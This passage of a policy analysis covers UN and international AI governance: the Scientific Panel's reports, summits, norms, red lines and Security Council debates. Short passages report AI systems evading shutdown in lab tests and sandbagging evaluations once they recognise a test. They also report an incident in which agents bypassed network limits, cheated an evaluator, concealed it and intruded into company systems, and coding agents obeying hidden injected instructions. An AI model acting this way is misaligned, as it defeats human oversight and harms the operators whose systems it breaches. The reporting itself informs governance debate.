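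The Panel supports the first half of that claim with test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Such tests stop being informative once the best models approach full marks, and a model may have seen the answers in training. METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, uses a more useful measure. It rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. The length of task that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Agents outperformed human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones.

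Among severe risks, the evidence is strongest for computer attacks. In April 2026 AI developers gave selected organisations early access to their most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find flaws in widely used software. Within weeks the models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had tested five million times. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with the same model could exploit the flaws that these teams patched.

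The members are much less sure about biological and chemical weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered biological agents, but the Panel lists the extent of the danger among the questions it cannot yet answer with confidence.

The Panel found that nobody can reliably keep highly autonomous systems under control or guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and can then produce misleading results, which undermines the tests that any regulator would rely on.

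The Panel considers existing safeguards inadequate. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some companies hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they define the threshold themselves and no outsider verifies it. The Panel's members rate developers' ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "almost none" for models with published weights. They also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, but the people who use these instruments rarely measure whether they work.

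It is harder to tell how sure the members are of all this. They use no graded scale of confidence and name no dissenters. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (they probably meant "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. Most of the disagreements they record concern economics. For example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members give no comparable account of how the 40 of them differ on loss of control. This is a serious gap, because the Panel describes documenting scientific disagreement as part of its mandate.

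The report also shows signs of haste. Its executive summary gives over 60% as the share of 2018 jobs that were new since 1945, but the chapter it summarizes gives roughly 60%, counts from 1940 and covers only the United States. The members call the rise in Firefox fixes a 1,000% surge, although their own numbers imply at least 1,300%. Neither error affects a conclusion about safety, but outside review might have caught both.

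### Does it duplicate the International AI Safety Report?

Scientists had already assessed many of these risks in a series of reports on general-purpose AI. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the series, which Bengio also chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report's scope is narrower than the Panel's. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it brings and how to make it safe.

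The two bodies define loss of control differently. The February report used the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, although they were improving in relevant areas, and it recorded wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published in September by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses the term for any case where people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. If engineers could stop an agent only after several failed attempts, that might count as loss of control under the Panel's definition but not under the February report's. The Panel's more alarmed tone therefore reflects its broader definition as well as new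 events.

The charge of duplication is partly justified. Four of the Panel's members, including Bengio, also worked on the February report, as did Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel cites the February report for several of its main points on safety, such as the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act before the evidence is complete or wait until it may be too late. The Preliminary Report adds little to the February report on frontier risks.

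The Panel replies that it is a standing UN body, while other assessments suffer from a limited geographical mandate, a sectoral perspective or a lack of continuity. The point about continuity is fair, because the other series grew out of summits that governments could stop holding. The Panel also covers problems that matter most outside the countries that build frontier models. One example is machine translation for Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. It has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". For a health ministry in the region, such errors are a more immediate safety problem than loss of control over AI.

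A sensible division of labour would have the International AI Safety Report assess frontier systems in detail. The Panel could then check and adopt its findings, explain what they mean for countries that only use the technology, and spend most of its own effort on what the report leaves out.

### Should governments approve the text?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. Its scientists draft a long assessment, which outside experts and governments review. Delegates from member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the lead authors until nobody objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full assessment.

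| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | Climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Two UN bodies |
| Who writes it | 40 appointed members | A chair and more than 100 experts | Hundreds of volunteer scientists |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
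| What governments do | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Pace | A report every year, plus briefs | Roughly a report every year | A full assessment every five to nine years |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dispute the science later. In 2021 the IPCC's member governments, including major oil exporters, accepted the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. But approval does not guarantee later support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report.

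Government approval also weakens the text. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates in Berlin had approved the summary of his chapter only after removing about three quarters of it, including whatever made any one government uncomfortable. His example is especially relevant because an AI panel would also have to write about international cooperation.

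IPCC reports also take years. The IPCC completed its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023. Even the special report on 1.5°C, which governments requested in December 2015, took almost three years. If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle kept doubling every seven months, the slowest rate in the Panel's range, it would grow about 30-fold in that time.

The Panel has no such procedure, and its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI). The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, by contrast, each have a plenary of member states that decides how they prepare and approve reports. This difference was partly unplanned. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel, so they adopted a vague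 resolution. It argues that a panel like this needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

For AI, that vagueness has probably done more good than harm. The areas of convergence in the Global Dialogue's summary, which the co-chairs wrote with every government in mind, don't mention loss of control, although the Panel's members discussed it at length in the same month as the Dialogue. The United States opposed the Panel from the start, so an approval session could easily have removed the passages on company-set thresholds or blocked the report. But no government has committed itself to the findings, and any government can ignore them.

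Governments can be involved without each having a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a separate advisory council review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The Panel could also adopt, without any government's permission, the IPCC's rounds of outside review and its scale of likelihood, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

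### Can yearly reports keep up?

An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. At the pace the Panel describes, the tasks that agents can complete become three to eight times longer between reports. The top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam was outdated within months. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for a model that could use tools, though the testing conditions may have differed.

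The evidence on loss of control changed even faster. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed mainly to laboratory tests. But between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that engineers meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for the Panel's 21 September brief on the incident.

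The Panel uses thematic briefs like this one to respond more quickly. The resolution lets members issue them whenever they think it necessary, and this one came out about two months after the events, as an "advance unedited version" that they can update. Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: an AI system with the wrong goal, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it do so. He said all three had now occurred "in a real system, not a laboratory". The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They set out options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but made no recommendations.

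Fast briefs also bring the Panel into ongoing disputes. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. OpenAI had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and failed to enforce the rules. They think the brief presents a company's failure of security and oversight as unexplained machine behavior, and treats the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed humanlike motives. In their view, existing liability law gives governments grounds to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. Dignum was a member of the advisory body that first proposed the Panel.

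Their criticism is partly right. A panel that is not allowed to make recommendations exerts much of its influence through the cases it studies and the causes it stresses, so the framing matters. But the Panel's press release does name neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The brief also discusses liability, and warns that courts would struggle to establish causation and that the losses could be too large for one firm to cover. Even if OpenAI were negligent and fully liable, regulators would still need to answer the scientific question of whether the same training methods will produce similar behaviour in the next model.

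The second brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists under 20 November 2026, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. It found that a country can benefit without building frontier models, and it confirmed the warning from Geneva about weaker safety protections in some languages. According to Digital Watch, China had urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" when the Assembly appointed the members. With only 40 part-time members, the Panel will have to choose between subjects like capacity-building and the next frontier incident.

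### No right to see inside the companies

The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand documents, test an unreleased model or interview a developer's staff. The climate panel also lacks these powers but needs them less, because scientists can measure atmospheric temperature without an oil company's consent and industrialised countries report their emissions under a treaty. By contrast, much of the important evidence about frontier AI belongs to a few companies.

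The brief on the OpenAI incident shows what the Panel can do without a right of access. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. These sources were enough for a detailed account of an incident that was already public, but relying on them would not help with an incident that a company kept to itself. The Panel also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

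Members from industry cannot close this gap, because they may not be free to share what their employers know. The national AI safety institutes would be a better source, as some of them test models before release under voluntary agreements. They could pass on results with the commercial secrets removed, as Finlay suggested in Geneva when she called for links between the Panel and the institutes. The companies would still have to consent, and the institutes' governments might refuse to share results with security implications. The Panel could put some pressure on companies by publishing a list of the evidence it had requested and naming those that declined to provide it.

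### What the 2027 report would need

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Governments could use it to set thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which a developer must run more tests, add safeguards or hold a model back. The Preliminary Report doesn't contain enough information to set them. It notes that the best score on CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, but it doesn't say at what score an untrained criminal could use such a model to shut down a hospital's network.

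To fill this gap, the Panel would need studies in which people attempt the same harmful task, in a safe simulation, with and without a model's help. The difference between the two groups' results shows how much danger the model adds. For each type of harm, the Panel's members would have to link test scores to this difference in their report, and state how confident they are and how much the tests might understate a model's abilities, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. The Panel has already concluded that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, so a threshold for the model alone would not be enough.

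Evidence on safeguards matters just as much. The Preliminary Report includes one useful figure: attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A regulator would want the same measurement for each major safeguard, repeated after developers had tried to fix it. The report should also state whether each figure comes from the developer alone or has been checked independently.

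None of this would break the rule against prescribing policy. The climate panel calculated that, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the world could emit about 500 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020, but it did not tell governments to adopt that limit. The AI Panel could likewise tell governments which safeguards a model with a given score would need to keep a certain risk below a level they choose. The calculation would be much harder, because AI has no single quantity like tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each type of harm would need its own scale.

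The members also have little time, because they must present their annual report at the Global Dialogue in May. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, governments may then decide the future of the Panel's mandate when they review the Global Digital Compact. Members who want the Panel to continue will therefore have a reason to avoid offending the governments whose companies they assess.

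## Can the UN set norms that states and companies follow?

The Scientific Panel can describe a risk but is not allowed to tell anyone what to do about it. States can make recommendations through UNESCO and the General Assembly, and since 2021 they have adopted several texts on how governments and companies should use AI. None is binding, so their effect depends on what governments and companies choose to do with them.

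### How a voluntary text can change conduct

Negotiators begin by agreeing on shared terms. President Joe Biden put the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the title of an executive order on AI in October 2023. American diplomats used it in the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024, Chinese diplomats repeated it in theirs that July, and it is now the first theme of the Global Dialogue. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the UN still uses the phrase. Shared terms achieve little if governments accept them only because each can interpret them differently, which is the problem Infosys had with "transparency".

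Officials can copy the vocabulary of UN norms into something binding, such as a law, a purchasing contract or a technical standard. The UN's best precedent with companies is its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should look for and address harm to people in their operations and supply chains. France made a version of this compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, Germany followed in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive in 2024. This process took thirteen years, most countries have no such law, and the EU narrowed its directive before companies had to comply. Purchasing rules are faster because a ministry can often write them without asking parliament, but they only affect companies that want the contract.

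States can also turn a norm into a treaty. The Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and by 1967 states had written most of it into the Outer Space Treaty. They moved quickly because the United States and the Soviet Union already agreed on the main points. Without such agreement, a norm can stay voluntary for decades. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that around 100 countries failed to start negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

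A norm exposes states that openly violate it to more political pressure. Other governments can cite the rule against a state that accepted it, and that state then has to deny the act or argue for an exception. Its critics also find it easier to agree on sanctions. But someone has to detect the violation, identify who was responsible and be willing to confront them.

### What states have asked for on AI

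UNESCO's 193 members adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Its clearest prohibition is that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The Recommendation also asks governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, keep humans responsible for them, and report to UNESCO every four years on what they have done. The United States was not a member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

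It is hard to tell how much the Recommendation has changed what governments do. Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, and in 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. But the bill sorts AI systems into levels of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, so UNESCO was at most one influence. The EU has banned social scoring, but the European Commission proposed that ban seven months before UNESCO's members adopted their text. China adopted the Recommendation too and still runs one of the world's largest camera surveillance systems. UNESCO has no procedure for finding that a member has broken the rule.

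In February 2024 eight organisations, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Mastercard, also agreed with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation in their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them.

The General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024 came from rival governments. The United States led the first, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. It includes a call to "refrain from or cease" using non-military AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights. The resolution does not name any such systems or assign anyone to identify them, so each government judges its own.

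China led the July resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It calls for training, technology sharing and a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". A reader could easily take that last phrase as criticism of American restrictions on chip exports. The United States still supported the resolution, but it kept the restrictions.

Within four months, each of the two leading AI powers had backed the other's text. This was possible largely because neither text required them to change a policy. Their backing also did not commit later governments. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the American leadership of 2024 with the position of the second Trump administration, whose delegate rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2025.

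### Voluntary norms in cyberspace

The AI texts are too recent to have much of a compliance record. The UN's norms for state behavior in cyberspace are older, and like the AI texts, they deal with a technology that states use in secret and that private companies largely build and run.

Russia first brought cybersecurity to the General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly set up a series of small expert groups. In 2015, a group with members from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. A later working group open to every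 UN member reaffirmed the norms by consensus in 2021, and in 2025 the Assembly set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to continue the talks.

On 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly adopted the norms, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage. Russia, which had helped to write the norms, denied responsibility.

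Other states that helped write the norms have also tested them. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to energy, water and transport networks in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the report is right, the hackers may not have broken the norm on infrastructure, which is about damage, because they had not yet damaged anything. The United States, which has long promoted the norms, reportedly used cyber operations to support its military action in Venezuela in January 2026, according to the Stimson Center think tank's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

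The norms have been more useful for responding to attacks than for preventing them. When Russia disabled the Viasat satellite network an hour before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU condemned the attack as contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. The United States cited the norm on infrastructure later that year, when Albania blamed Iran for an attack on its government's systems and broke off diplomatic relations. The EU has also sanctioned Russian, Chinese and North Korean hackers. None of this stopped Russian attacks on Ukraine, and in December 2023 hackers knocked out the country's largest mobile operator.

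A government that decides against a cyberattack because of a norm leaves no trace of the decision, so nobody can show that the norms have had no effect. But they clearly have not restrained governments with a strong reason to break them. The more reliable benefits are practical, such as a shared directory in which more than 100 governments have named officials to contact during a cyber incident.

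In September 2015, the United States and China made a bilateral promise not to steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The United States had been threatening sanctions over such theft. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun in 2014, before the deal. By 2018, American officials had concluded that the theft was continuing. The promise may have worked for a time because it was narrow and backed by a specific threat.

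Norms on frontier AI would be harder to police than either of these. The victim of a cyberattack has a strong reason to investigate, but a developer that skips a safety test may harm nobody for months, and outsiders may never learn that the test was skipped.

### The call for red lines

In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of 22 September 2025, a group of scientists and public figures urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. They wanted these red lines to be clear, verifiable and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign.

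More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and over 300 have now signed. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Both co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, Bengio and Ressa, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

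The organisers give examples of possible red lines but don't endorse any, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. This table lists five of the examples, with an obvious difficulty for each in the last column. Other examples include autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, the impersonation of humans, and the safety of children.

| Example of a prohibition | What it builds on | What makes it hard to police |
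|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | A 2024 understanding between the US and Chinese leaders | States keep their launch systems secret |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO's Recommendation | Governments would have to police themselves |
| Deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | The biological and chemical weapons conventions | The same knowledge helps doctors and vaccine makers |
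| AI that copies or significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation | A statement by Chinese and American scientists | A company could authorise it and stay within the rule |
| AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | Guidelines that experts and civil society groups supported in 2018 | A system that stops in a test may not stop in use |

The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. They held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up at each. That is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour having some, and agreeing on an area of risk is much easier than agreeing on a rule. Most governments would accept that AI should not help terrorists make a virus, but they would find it harder to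 agree on which answers a model must refuse to give a biologist.

The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is also a weaker precedent than the campaign's organisers suggest when they credit it with establishing a crucial global norm. The General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and the United Kingdom, which voted against it, continued to allow the cloning of embryos for research. Russia's draft on AI governance split the committee that approved it, so states that oppose it could disregard it in the same way.

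By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The organisers had hoped that the Scientific Panel would write a brief on red lines and that the Geneva Dialogue would end with an agreed list. The Panel's two briefs covered other subjects, and the co-chairs' areas of convergence contained no prohibitions. The organisers had then wanted either the General Assembly to pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers to launch treaty talks.

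The nearest thing to such a group appeared on 22 September 2026, a year after the launch, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing would not itself ban anything, but governments would need test results to enforce most of the red lines. Two days later, the campaign's organisers narrowed their request. The *Statement on RSI 2026*, from CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group, AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

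Some lawyers also want governments to go beyond voluntary norms. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of technology companies make international legal work urgent.

### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council can skip the slow path from norm to law. It did so on 28 April 2004 with resolution 1540, several months after investigators had exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council used its coercive powers, which come from Chapter VII of the Charter, to place three duties on every state:

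- to give no support to non-state groups that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- to pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or use these weapons
- to secure the relevant materials and control their export

No state had to sign or ratify anything. President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in September 2003, and the Council adopted it about seven months later. Compliance has been slower. Many governments missed the six-month deadline for their first report, although more than 180 have now submitted one. A committee of the Council's members reviews progress and matches states with offers of help, but it cannot punish a government that does nothing.

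The vote was unanimous partly because the resolution required little of the five permanent members. All five had nuclear weapons, but the duties were aimed at terrorists and smugglers rather than at their arsenals. A resolution on frontier AI, by contrast, would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers. Their governments would rarely need to use their vetoes, because diplomats seldom call a vote on a draft they know a permanent member will block.

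### The Council's debates on AI

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions such as holding a meeting, and the Council has met on AI repeatedly. At the first meeting, in July 2023, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, as Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reported. The United States hosted the second formal debate, in December 2024.

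South Korea's president chaired the Council's next debate, on 24 September 2025. Poland's president said that the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, and Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, lists South Korea and the United Kingdom among those that favoured formal controls on military AI. Russia maintained that any work by the Council would duplicate talks elsewhere. An analysis by the Stimson Center concluded that speakers had raised so many different threats that the Council would have to narrow its focus, and that Slovenia's suggestion of regular briefings was a more practical way forward.

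On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to keep following AI's implications for peace and security. It contained no position on how to govern AI, and the other eleven members of the Security Council did not sign it.

France brought the subject back to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, in the Council's first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) sets out France's argument that the subject belongs there as a matter of international security, because AI gives more people access to expertise in computer attacks, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends.

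Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members. All four wanted better international reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do. Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents do. Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

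The permanent members disagreed. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that it could not ignore the executives "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls, and China's spoke of giving equal weight to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. The United States and Russia both opposed international controls, and either could have vetoed a binding text.

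Even weaker texts are hard to agree on. A presidential statement, which the Council's president reads out on behalf of all 15 members, is not binding but needs every member's agreement. According to Global Issues, members were due to adopt one on terrorism that same month, after reportedly tense talks that partly concerned its language on new technology.

On 18 November 2026 the Council took a small step towards following the subject regularly, when an informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time. Six days later, at another open debate, Guterres said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility and that companies must be accountable too, Xinhua reported. He wanted governments to put safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

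If the Security Council adopts a binding rule on AI, it will most likely concern biological weapons. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on these weapons, so his government may be less hostile to global rules here than elsewhere. But resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to make such weapons, whatever tools they use. A new resolution would add something only if it placed duties on AI developers, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge or checking who uses them.

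The Security Council might not need a new resolution. Resolution 1540 already requires states to control technology that is on national control lists and could be used to design a biological weapon. A government that put certain AI models on its list could argue that this duty covers them. Other states would not have to agree, and the committee that oversees the resolution works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any guidance that extended the duty to AI models in every country.

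## What have the AI summits achieved?

The first AI summit, in November 2023, produced a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. China and the United States, which can each veto a binding Security Council order on AI, both endorsed it. Governments have held three more summits since then. The number of endorsers has more than tripled, and the declarations no longer mention severe risks.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not | Severe risks in the text |
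|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | No government that attended | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | China, which attended | Chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and the United Kingdom | None |
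| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had endorsed the Bletchley text | None |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government kept the first summit small. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, and all agreed to the declaration, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration a year later. In its strongest passage, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They said the danger came from misuse and problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

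Their promises were much weaker. They would study the risks together, develop national policies that could differ, and meet again in 2024. No government had to change a law, so the agreement had little depth. It mainly affected what governments talked about, and Oweke credits it with creating a shared international vocabulary for frontier risks. On the second day, a smaller group, without China, agreed with several companies that governments should have a role in testing new models.

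Besides leading to the International AI Safety Report, the summit spread the idea that a government should have its own institute for testing frontier models. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced one that week.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met online on the first day, and ten of them, along with the EU, agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers met in person on the second day and issued a longer statement on risks, which 27 states and the EU signed. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign the ministers' statement. Chinese officials attended the summit and joined the safety discussions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe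 AI risks* does not explain why China did not sign.

The ministers at the Seoul summit went further than the Bletchley Declaration. They said AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They also agreed to develop shared thresholds for these risks and to have proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in France. This is the most demanding promise in any of the summit texts, but the statement governments agreed on in Paris nine months later contained no thresholds.

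### Paris, February 2025

France's AI Action Summit drew participants from over 100 countries. Its statement first listed 58 states, including China, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Climate Action later counted 61. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

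The signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only AI risk they said they would keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which mostly means false or misleading content. Their priorities were access to AI, innovation, jobs, the environment and international coordination. They also reaffirmed that they would start the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, six months before the General Assembly set the terms for both.

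The lasting products of the Paris summit have little to do with severe risks. Governments and other founders launched a platform to fund AI in the public interest, and the International Energy Agency set up an observatory on AI's electricity use.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India opened the fourth summit to the public, and 300,000 people came. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

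The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was released on Saturday 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It had refused to endorse the declaration at the Paris summit. The day before the New Delhi Declaration was released, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

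Published counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers differ because governments kept joining. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) adds Bangladesh. Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined by 24 February, when IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported a total of 91 countries and organisations. The endorsers include China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and every G7 country.

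So many rivals could agree because the text places no obligations on them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety". The passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The endorsers also "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a playbook on training workers. It is too early to tell which of these will last.

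Brookings suggests that the American endorsement of the declaration may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the endorsement is weak evidence because nothing in the declaration would have constrained an American company or regulator. A better test would be whether the United States would sign the Bletchley text again.

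### What companies promised in Seoul

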